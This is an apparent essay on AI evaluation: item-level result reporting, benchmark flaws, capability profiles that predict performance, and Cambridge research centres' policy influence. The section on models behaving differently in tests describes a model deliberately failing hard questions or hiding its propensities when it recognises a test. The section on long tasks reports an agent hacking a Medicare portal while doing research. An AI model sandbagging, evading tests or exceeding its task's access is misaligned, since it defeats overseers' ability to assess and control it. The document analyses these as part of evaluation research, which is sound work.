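The individual answers help System B's developer work out why it fails and what to fix. They also let other people ask questions that the hospital didn't think of. A kidney specialist could sort the same 1,000 answers by whether the patient had kidney disease, even if nobody had labelled the test questions that way.

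Burnell and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. An AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but a closer look at its errors showed that it missed some cancers that all six found. The researchers couldn't easily explain why. A hospital that replaced its radiologists because of the system's better average performance would have missed those cancers too.

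Breakdowns can also mislead, because scores on small groups of questions can be low or high by chance. If researchers sorted some of System A's answers into 20 categories of ten questions each, there would be about a 77% chance of at least one category having a score of 70% or lower through bad luck alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied tests, choosing the categories in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

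### Cost, secrecy and leaked questions

Detailed reporting takes work because somebody has to label the questions, and Burnell and colleagues accept that the amount of effort should depend on how bad a failure would be. Releasing the system's answers takes less work, since they already exist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that what remains is mostly converting, checking and uploading files.

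Keeping the answers private also costs other people money, because they have to repeat the tests to get them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) estimate that repeating just the tests in their shared database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That excludes the cost of testing agents, which is much higher.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A company may not want competitors to study its model's mistakes or train their own models on its answers. It could publish only whether each answer was right, or show the full answers to an auditor in confidence. Burnell and colleagues say funders could require academics to share their results, but they suggest little more than encouraging companies to do so. Their co-author Melanie Mitchell admitted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research* that new publication practices can't do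 everything when so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested the next step might be regulatory approval, as for medical products.

The 2023 article doesn't discuss the risk that published questions will end up in training data. A model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that publishing questions makes it easier for developers to filter them out and lets outsiders investigate suspicious scores. Filtering works only if developers want to do it. More convincingly, the paper also suggests keeping some questions private, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing everything after a delay. Each option still leaves some people unable to check the results for a while, and questions about making weapons may have to stay private permanently.

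### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new frontier model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. These cards can be very long, but for most benchmarks they give a total score, sometimes with a breakdown, and quote only selected answers. In 2023, OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a bar exam. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell said this score was not enough to decide whether to trust the model with legal work, because the questions it failed might be important or common.

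The best recent evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 102,000 published results from system cards, leaderboards, papers and other sources. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the published information left out at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to compare it with.

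Developers recorded their test settings less completely than outsiders did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark. Outsiders had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers had recorded none. The database may have missed a setting that a developer mentioned in a footnote, so the true figure for developers could be above zero.

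The test setup can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with another setup, and OpenAI highlighted that figure, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Both scores are genuine, but someone who saw only one would misjudge how much the setup matters.

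Averages still hide weaknesses in the best models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of professional work but judged it bad at software engineering. A software company would care more about the second finding. However, the benchmark averages fewer than 20 tasks per field (206 tasks across 11 fields), so its results for individual fields could be flukes of the kind described above.

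### Who releases the individual answers

Academics and non-profits release most instance-level results. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues praised HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, for doing so. Shared archives now exist too. OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models, and the database that Batzner and colleagues run accepts individual answers but doesn't require them.

Researchers have already used these archives to find problems that averages hid. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero. Anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that the model couldn't reason at all, but when the researchers ran it themselves, it gave real answers and got a few right.

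OpenEval reports a stranger fault in bAbI, an older test of simple deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. Models' successes and failures depended on which animal was the correct answer. Questions with the answer "sheep" formed one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" formed another. The test was therefore partly measuring which animals a model tends to name.

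### What reviews of benchmarks found

Better reporting can't fix a badly designed test. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the benchmark papers included evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

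Many benchmarks reuse questions that are easy to obtain, which can bias the results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A score of 90% on 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and on 100 questions it is about six. Many small leads on leaderboards could therefore be luck. Instance-level results, which show how a model did on each question, would help too, because they let researchers compare two models more precisely on the same questions.

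According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a separate review for the European Commission's research centre identified nine systemic problems with benchmarks, including misaligned incentives and the risk that developers will game the tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers from 2024 or earlier, so some newer benchmarks may be better.

### Right once or right every time

Most benchmark scores also don't show how consistently a model answers. A model can answer a question correctly today and get it wrong tomorrow, and a test that asks only once won't detect this. In November 2026, Google researchers published a benchmark that does, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants.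 To pass a family, a model must answer every variant correctly on repeated tries.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be consistent, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. Each of the top five solved every question at least once in four tries, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

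The gap would have been larger if the mistakes were spread at random, like System A's. With four tries at each of four variants, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster in certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists misjudged positions and miscounted objects among the most common errors. People who use these models to read text therefore have less to worry about than people who use them to inspect photographs, but readers can't see that difference from either the 97% or the 85.8%.

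The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already failed, and they preferred questions where a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore shows the difference between being right once and being right every time better than it shows how often models fail at everyday tasks.

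That difference matters most for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, an agent will finish a 25-step job less than half the time. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but a customer can't tell how pessimistic it is from a single-try score.

Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of the 544 questions and kept the rest private so they wouldn't leak into training data. Outsiders can therefore inspect only about a fifth of the exam. For the rest, they have to trust Google, which sells some of the models it tested.

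## Can tests predict what an AI system will do on new tasks?

Hospitals and regulators often want to know how an AI system will handle a task that isn't in any test, but an average score on one set of questions poorly predicts performance on another. Researchers at CFI and the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain have spent several years looking for measurements that better predict performance on new tasks. José Hernández-Orallo, who is affiliated with both, worked on most of the papers.

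### Performance and capability

Performance is how well a system did on a particular set of tasks, while a capability is a property of the system that helps to explain the result and should stay the same when the tasks change. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the high jump. An athlete who clears 85% of attempts may have been jumping over very low bars. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is more useful, because we can then predict failure at three.

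A single test result rarely shows what a system can do, because it usually has several possible explanations. For example, in the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans began to fail. The horse had been reacting to small movements people made when the taps reached the right number.

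### Looking for food in a virtual arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory that copies the classic set-up of animal cognition experiments. An AI agent moves around a three-dimensional arena in search of a reward. The environment came out in 2019, with a set of initially secret tasks for a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, analysed 68 of the competition's entrants without knowing their designs. They chose 69 simple tasks in which the reward varied in size, distance and position. They used each agent's successes and failures to estimate its ability to navigate (from 0 to 5.3) and to see (from 0 to 1.9). They also estimated any preference for left or right, and how much of its behaviour was unexplained noise.

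The agent Juohmaru succeeded 54% of the time. It did worse when rewards were smaller, further away or behind it, and its estimated abilities were middling, at 2.50 for navigation and 0.92 for vision. Another agent, sparklemotion, succeeded 36% of the time, but its failures had little to do with how hard the task was. Its estimates were 0.40 for navigation and 0.59 for vision, with more noise. Juohmaru's failures are therefore easier to anticipate, which the success rates alone don't show. The estimates are rough, however. Juohmaru's navigation estimate has a standard deviation of 1.08, a fifth of the whole scale.

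The researchers then held back a fifth of the tasks and tried to predict the results, repeating this 15 times. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the estimated profiles predicted results better than the average did. For agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, the average is already a good prediction.

### Working backwards from results

Burden and colleagues call their method a "measurement layout". It is a statistical model that connects the features of a task to the capabilities it requires, and those to the chance of success. In its simplest form, the relationship is

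P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − demand))

The model gives a system a 50% chance of success when its capability equals the task's demand, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. When a task needs two capabilities and one can't make up for the other, the model multiplies the chances of success for each.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent reaches the food in 9 of 10 tasks where the food is in plain sight, but in only 2 of 10 where it rolls behind a wall. The distances are the same, so the agent probably lacks object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. If it can navigate to the food 90% of the time, it must be coping with the wall in about 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 22% of cases. The formula gives 22% when capability is 1.25 below demand, so if the wall tasks have an object permanence demand of 2, the agent's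 capability is about 0.75.

We can now predict how the agent will do on new tasks. If a task's demand for object permanence is 1, the agent should cope with the wall 44% of the time and reach the food 0.44 × 0.9 = 39% of the time. If the demand is 3, it should reach the food about 9% of the time. The agent's average over all twenty tasks was 55%, which would be a bad forecast for both. The real method uses many features at once and gives a range for each capability.

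Burden and colleagues split into two teams to check whether the method finds the right capabilities. One team invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on a test of object permanence. The other team tried to work out each agent's strengths and weaknesses from the results alone, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. This team was good at recognising agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason.

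It could not identify the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to the last place where the reward was visible. This is a serious weakness, because the fraudsters are like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Better statistics probably won't help if the trick works on every task in the test. The designers would need to add tasks where it fails, for example by letting the reward keep rolling after it goes out of sight.

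### General scales

An expert has to design a separate measurement layout for each kind of task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed one set of scales for all kinds of written tasks. The preprint came out in March 2025, and *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026. Seven of the preprint's 25 authors listed CFI as an affiliation, and three others were elsewhere at Cambridge. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the University of Cambridge led the work, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia.

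Eleven of the 18 scales measure how much a task demands cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five measure how much it demands knowledge, for example of the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual the task is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question, and how long a competent person would need for it, because a long task offers more chances for mistakes. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

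Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, and one in a thousand could answer one at level 4. Researchers have since tried to replace this rule with better figures. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses language models to estimate how the world's population would have done on real tests, based on the results of people who took them.

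Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level with three examples. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1, and worked out an ability profile for each. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

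Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The ratings also show which abilities benchmarks test. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in having more knowledge. Models that reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

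Cambridge Judge Business School says the study resolves the debate about whether AI can reason, because the tests with conflicting results required different levels of the same abilities. This is a good explanation of the conflicting results, but it leaves open whether a model that gets the right answer is reasoning or using a trick, which is what many people in the debate want to know.

### How good were the predictions?

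Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict from the 19 numbers whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a program that used a numerical summary of the words in the question and with a small Llama model trained on the full text.

The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would giving every question the model's average success rate. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

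| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings tied with the trained Llama model on familiar kinds of question and did better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, their predicted chances were off by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, the program needed about four seconds of computing for each model, while the Llama method took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

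A score of 0.75 means one comparison in four is wrong. That may be good enough for choosing which of two models should answer a question, but I wouldn't use it to decide that a doctor can stop checking the answers.

The predictions were also worse for the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the prediction score for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think a shortage of very hard questions partly explains this, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. They suggest adding a second set of levels, from 5 to 10. The best models of December 2026 are much stronger than o1, so we would probably learn little about their limits from the original questions.

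### Did larger models become less reliable?

Some of the same researchers had already found that users have trouble predicting when a model will fail. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), also published in *Nature*, compared older and newer models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models generally did better on questions that people found easier, but there was no level of difficulty at which users could count on even the larger models to be right. Early models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking them frequently missed the errors.

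The newer models got more questions right overall, though the paper's title may suggest otherwise. But it was harder to know when to trust their answers.

Models have since become much more accurate. On Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 41% right and o1 got 84%. But in Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best models gave inconsistent answers to some questions that people find easy.

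### What models tend to do

More capability normally makes success more likely, but with some other traits, either too much or too little can hurt. For example, a model can be too cautious to take good bets or reckless enough to take bad ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call such traits propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They replace the single curve in the formula with the product of two curves, so that the chance of success is highest in a middle range and falls on either side.

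They tested whether this improved predictions for 12 models on six benchmarks not designed to measure propensities. Prediction is hardest when the benchmark is new to the predictor. In that case, adding propensities raised the score slightly, by 0.019 on average, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. There was no clear gain on familiar benchmarks.

The same paper is the closest thing to a replication of the general scales, although several of its authors also worked on the scales. On a separate set of 360 questions, a predictor using only ratings of capability demands scored about 0.68, well below the 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues reported for new questions of a familiar kind, but it had far fewer examples to learn from.

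In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied a similar approach to jobs. They asked 410 employees which mental abilities their work required, then compared the answers with the ability profiles of six AI systems. The systems' strengths and weaknesses varied more between abilities than between model families. A company unhappy with how its AI system handles a task may therefore gain little by switching to another developer's system. The method ranks tasks by how well they suit a system but doesn't give a probability of success, so the researchers recommend it only for deciding what to try first.

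### From capability to risk

The connection between measuring AI and making it safe goes back to *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020). The paper argued that researchers relied too much on contrasts such as specialised versus general AI. It proposed treating generality, capability and control (how much power a system has over its surroundings and itself) as quantities. Burden was then at the University of York, and Hernández-Orallo was at Valencia and CFI.

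A single capability score would not distinguish a system that is excellent at chemistry and bad at everything else from one that is fairly good at chemistry, planning and deception. The first might be more dangerous when used by an expert who can do the rest, while the second might be more dangerous on its own, especially if it has internet access and a bank account. The amount of compute used in training, which several laws use as a rough stand-in for capability, would not distinguish them either.

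CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes a project led by Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh on how generality affects the risks of different approaches to AGI.

An ability profile could help a regulator judge whether a model is likely to manage a dangerous task. A customer would use the profile to find tasks where the model nearly always succeeds, but a regulator would also have to consider tasks where it usually fails, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a step in making a weapon, and the attacker can recognise a correct answer, 20 independent tries give an 88% chance of getting one. The model could therefore be dangerous even if the demand of the step is well above its measured ability.

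### Can a language model rate the questions?

Prunty and colleagues argue that it isn't circular to have a language model rate how hard questions are for language models, because the rater only applies descriptions written by human experts. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people, who rated a sample of 900 cases and discussed their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 on average against the group's final ratings. The people's own ratings had scored 0.83 against each other before the discussion.

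All five people co-wrote the paper, and they sometimes lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest questions. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its own results were the easiest to predict. That could be a coincidence, since Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable. The best evidence for the ratings is that they helped predict the results of models from other companies, which would be unlikely if the ratings were arbitrary.

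### Demands that nobody listed

A profile can also be wrong because a task requires something that isn't on the list. One of the artificial agents in Burden and colleagues' experiment had object permanence only in tasks with cups. Their model couldn't represent the type of task, so the profile it produced wrongly described the agent as lacking object permanence and having trouble with platforms.

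Language models have odder weaknesses. In the bAbI test, for example, success depended partly on which animal was the answer, and none of the 18 scales measures that. The scale for unusual tasks may detect some of these weaknesses, but even a very common question can contain a word that causes a particular model to fail. Researchers can look for these weaknesses by examining questions where a confident prediction was wrong, if someone has published the model's individual answers.

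### Models that behave differently in tests

The formula assumes that a system is trying to succeed. If a model deliberately failed every question above level 3, it would look like a weaker model that couldn't answer them. If it instead failed questions at random, the results would look noisy, which might make the testers suspicious.

Instructions can also change a model's behaviour. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told models to be more or less cautious, most followed the instructions closely. A customer whose instructions differ from the tester's may therefore get a model with different propensities. Measuring propensities helps, but a model that recognises a test could hide them too.

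### Long tasks

Agents' performance is the hardest to predict. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that needed long answers or had several correct ones, because a program had to mark them, but much of an agent's work is of this kind. An agent that has to repair a website might change one line or rewrite the whole program, and its choice determines how hard the next step will be, so nobody can rate that step's demands in advance.

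Some of the abilities that long tasks require are also hard to rate. Prunty and colleagues used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate the demands of their test questions. The two sets of ratings barely agreed on "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later) or on attention and self-restraint, so the researchers dropped both scales.

Even a good prediction of whether an agent will complete a task would leave out much of what matters about its behavior. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 was researching medical spending. Rating the difficulty of that research might have helped predict whether the agent would finish it, but not that it would hack the portal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when agents do long tasks, but they have not yet tested this.

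## What influence has the research had on policy?

AI:FAR wants governments and companies to adopt its recommendations, and its researchers have had many chances to present them. Showing that the researchers gave advice is much easier than showing that anyone acted on it.

Much of the public information about the research's influence comes from the University of Cambridge itself. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically assesses British universities' research, including its effects outside academia, and helps to determine their funding. Universities describe these effects in short "impact case studies", according to UKRI (2023), Britain's research funding agency. Because the results affect their funding, universities have good reason to choose their best examples and present them favourably. For the 2021 exercise, Cambridge submitted one case study on CSER and another on CFI,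 and both are specific enough to check.

### How the advice reaches governments

CSER's most visible route to influencing policy is giving evidence to parliaments and ministries. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues advised a House of Lords committee on CSER's behalf in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. They recommended more regular horizon-scanning across government, early international agreements on military AI, and investment in regulation and auditing to hold technology developers accountable. In September 2021, Maas, Cooke and colleagues advised the Cabinet Office on its resilience strategy in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*.

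The Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning questioned both Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave of CFI. Committees choose their witnesses, so an invitation is a slightly better sign of influence than a submission to a public call for evidence, which proves little because anyone can make one.

Official documents sometimes cite the research. A House of Lords report on AI and a report from a programme led by the US Department of Homeland Security and Defense Intelligence Agency each cite the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI in a footnote. These footnotes are evidence that somebody found the work useful, but not that it changed a recommendation.

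Advisory roles are harder to assess because the advice is often private. According to his University of Cambridge profile, Belfield advised three governments, the EU, the UN, the OECD and leading technology companies, but the profile doesn't describe his advice or whether it was followed. Some appointees work in other parts of the university. Anna Korhonen, who directs the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, has joined the UN's new scientific panel on AI (CHIA, 2026). She has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but her seat isn't evidence of CSER's or CFI's influence.

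Researchers who move into government may have the most direct influence. Avin joined the AI Safety Institute on secondment in 2024, and he and Christopher Summerfield, a research director there, were to lead a programme of grants for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. That gave someone from Cambridge a say in which research the government funded. But CSER announced the secondment and the programme together, so the government may have chosen the programme's subject without him.

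Staff moves can also make support for an idea look broader than it is. Jess Whittlestone co-wrote CSER's evidence to the Lords. After moving to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), she co-wrote its evidence to a House of Commons inquiry, and CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises her case for more anticipatory regulation. A politician who read both submissions might count the organisations as separate supporters of an idea that the same person had argued for in both.

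### Four cases

In the table, "documented influence" means that someone with inside knowledge of the decision says the researchers changed it. "Plausible contribution" means that the researchers advised people who could affect the decision before it was made. "Coincidence in time" means only that their advice came before the decision.

| Possible effect | Dates | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
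| Design of Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2016–2018 | Statement from a civil servant | Documented influence |
| A group in the UK Parliament on future generations | 2018–2019 | Statements from its coordinator and co-chair | Documented influence |
| The EU's White Paper on AI | February 2020 | Cambridge's own advice | Plausible contribution at most |
| The UN decision to develop rules on autonomous weapons | 2018–2026 | Report of a UN meeting | Coincidence in time |

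The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a government advisory body founded in 2018. The University of Cambridge's case study on CFI, *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, says CFI was partly responsible for AI governance being included in the CDEI's remit. It traces the idea to a 2016 report by MPs and says they agreed with a suggestion from Huw Price.

In the paragraph that the case study cites, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* mentions joint evidence from CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two other groups, but doesn't name Price. The four groups had proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, like the 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. The paragraph also mentions a similar proposal from Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The MPs then recommended a standing commission on AI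 at the Alan Turing Institute. The government was already setting up a council on data ethics there, so Britain would probably have had a similar body without CFI.

The evidence about the CDEI's design is stronger. Cora Govett, a senior civil servant whose team worked on creating it, wrote that Cave "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work". She was in a position to know, although Cambridge chose which statements to submit. The case study also describes CFI as "one of many organisations lobbying" for a new body. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, a public summary with almost the same title, omits the other organisations and says CFI's research "led to" the inclusion of AI governance.

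CSER's clearest success is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a 2018 paper supervised by CSER researchers recommended such a group. CSER then created it with MPs and peers and hosted its secretariat for a year. The group's coordinator says, plausibly, that it would not exist without CSER's research. But all-party groups are informal and can't make policy. This one held five events on managing technological risks, with several speakers from CSER. Its co-chair, Lord Bird, also says his draft Future Generations Bill exists because of CSER.

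The same case study claims "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group. The only evidence it lists is a copy of the advice. *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020) was a reply to the White Paper four months after its publication, so that submission can't have influenced the White Paper, though earlier advice might have. The reply could have affected the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, but its comments on mandatory requirements and conformity assessments were about ideas the Commission had already put forward.

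The case study says CSER contributed to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 and cites a meeting's final report, which could confirm who took part. Governments agreed to start developing rules only in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion and pressure from many campaigners. CFI also led one of four tracks at the UN's AI for Good summit in 2018. Its case study says this "set the agenda" for all the UN bodies involved, but supports the claim with a web page showing that CFI led the track.

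### Advice that governments ignored or reversed

CFI's best-documented achievement ended when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its advisory board on 9 September 2023. The Record reported that the government had made no public announcement. At the time, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Critics said he was more interested in existential risks than in the current uses of AI that the board had worked on, such as software that predicts welfare fraud.

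CSER's subject had therefore become a priority just as the government closed the board of a body CFI had helped design. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued in 2019 that the two sets of concerns belonged together. In February 2024, another Lords committee complained that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

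The rest of the CDEI, by then called the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, announced in January 2025 that other parts of the science and technology department were absorbing its work. AI assurance, which includes auditing, went to a unit for AI opportunities. According to the announcement, the reorganisation would strengthen the department's work on ethics and assurance by putting specialists closer to the people adopting the technology.

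Britain has also been slow to regulate AI developers. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, the government had still not published a bill. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told MPs a month earlier that she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

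The briefing describes proposals from four research and campaign groups and cites nothing published by CSER or CFI, but counting citations would miss CFI's indirect influence. CFI did research to help define the remit of one of the four groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute. The head of the Nuffield Foundation, which set up the institute, said the institute's mission and strategy reflected CFI's conclusions.

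Sastry and colleagues' paper on compute discussed having developers report large training runs. A US executive order already required such reporting when the paper was published, so the order should not be credited to the paper. President Trump revoked the order less than a year after the paper's publication.

### Writing reports with AI companies

OpenAI employees helped write both the 2020 report on checking developers' claims and the compute paper. CFI has closer ties to Google DeepMind. The REF 2021 case study *AI narratives*, on how people imagine and discuss AI, lists a £175,000 grant from the company. In May 2026 DeepMind hired CFI's associate director, Henry Shevlin, to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

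Shevlin was to stay at CFI part-time. He co-directs Kinds of Intelligence, which works with AI:FAR on what tests can reveal about AI risks. Anyone in that position has a conflict of interest when the project examines a Google model, even if their judgment is sound.

CSER defends working closely with people in technology companies as a way to develop shared strategies. Company employees can identify proposals that would fail in practice and persuade their colleagues to adopt the others. OpenAI's April 2018 charter warned against competitive races, two months after CFI held a workshop with OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI delayed publishing some research in early 2019, and Cambridge's case study on CSER credits the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI for the delay.

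However, three of that report's authors worked for OpenAI. They may have contributed the ideas that OpenAI later followed, in which case the company influenced the academics. Cambridge's evidence is a statement from the Partnership on AI, which has AI companies among its members and later worked with CSER on publication norms. OpenAI's internal emails from 2018 and 2019 would be better evidence.

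One objection to writing with companies is that it affects which topics researchers choose. The 2020 report is about how developers can prove their claims about AI systems, which is a more comfortable question for OpenAI than whether anyone should build those systems. The Lords committee that criticised the narrow view of safety also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. The committee was concerned about government, but academics who depend on companies for access or money could have the same problem.

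Company authors might also soften a report's conclusions. The 2020 report's specific recommendation on audits was to set up a task force to study them, while CSER researchers writing without company co-authors asked for investment in regulation and auditing in their evidence to the Lords. This contrast only weakly supports the suspicion, because the 2020 report also concluded that regulation would have to make developers produce evidence. The compute paper doesn't endorse any of its twelve mechanisms, but its 19 authors had different views and might not have endorsed any even without OpenAI's involvement.

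Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 reports with OpenAI employees, but he still criticised companies later. *When the Chips Are Down*, which he co-wrote in 2026, describes how OpenAI and others used the race with China in their lobbying. His later criticism doesn't prove that the joint reports were independent. It would help if such reports identified who drafted each recommendation and let authors record their disagreements, so that readers could see whether the company's employees had opposed the stricter recommendations.

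### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose ten organisations ask a government to create an AI regulator, and each has an independent 30% chance of persuading it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%, and with nine organisations it would be about 96%. Each organisation adds only about one percentage point, yet all ten can truthfully say they called for the regulator before it existed.

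Several institutions share credit for the 2016 report by MPs. CFI cites the report in a case study as evidence of influence, and the Oxford Martin School (2016) announced that its own researchers had contributed evidence. Nesta had published its proposal for a commission before the committee's hearing in May.

Such calculations can also underestimate a group's influence. A proposal might succeed only because ten organisations support it, and an adviser might speed up a decision by two years or remove its worst clause. The CDEI might have been set up without Cave, but with a different design.

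Drafts of official documents would be some of the best evidence of influence. If the European Commission released drafts of its White Paper from before and after its discussions with CSER, outsiders could see whether anything changed. Distinctive recommendations are also easier to trace than common ones. The MPs credited the idea of a "Warnock-style" commission to only two submissions, but almost anyone could have called for more auditing.

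Universities also choose successes for their case studies and leave out failures. An outside researcher could instead list every recommendation CSER and CFI made to governments in a given year, then check which ones officials adopted, rejected or never answered. The researcher could also interview officials Cambridge had not chosen, including some who rejected the advice.
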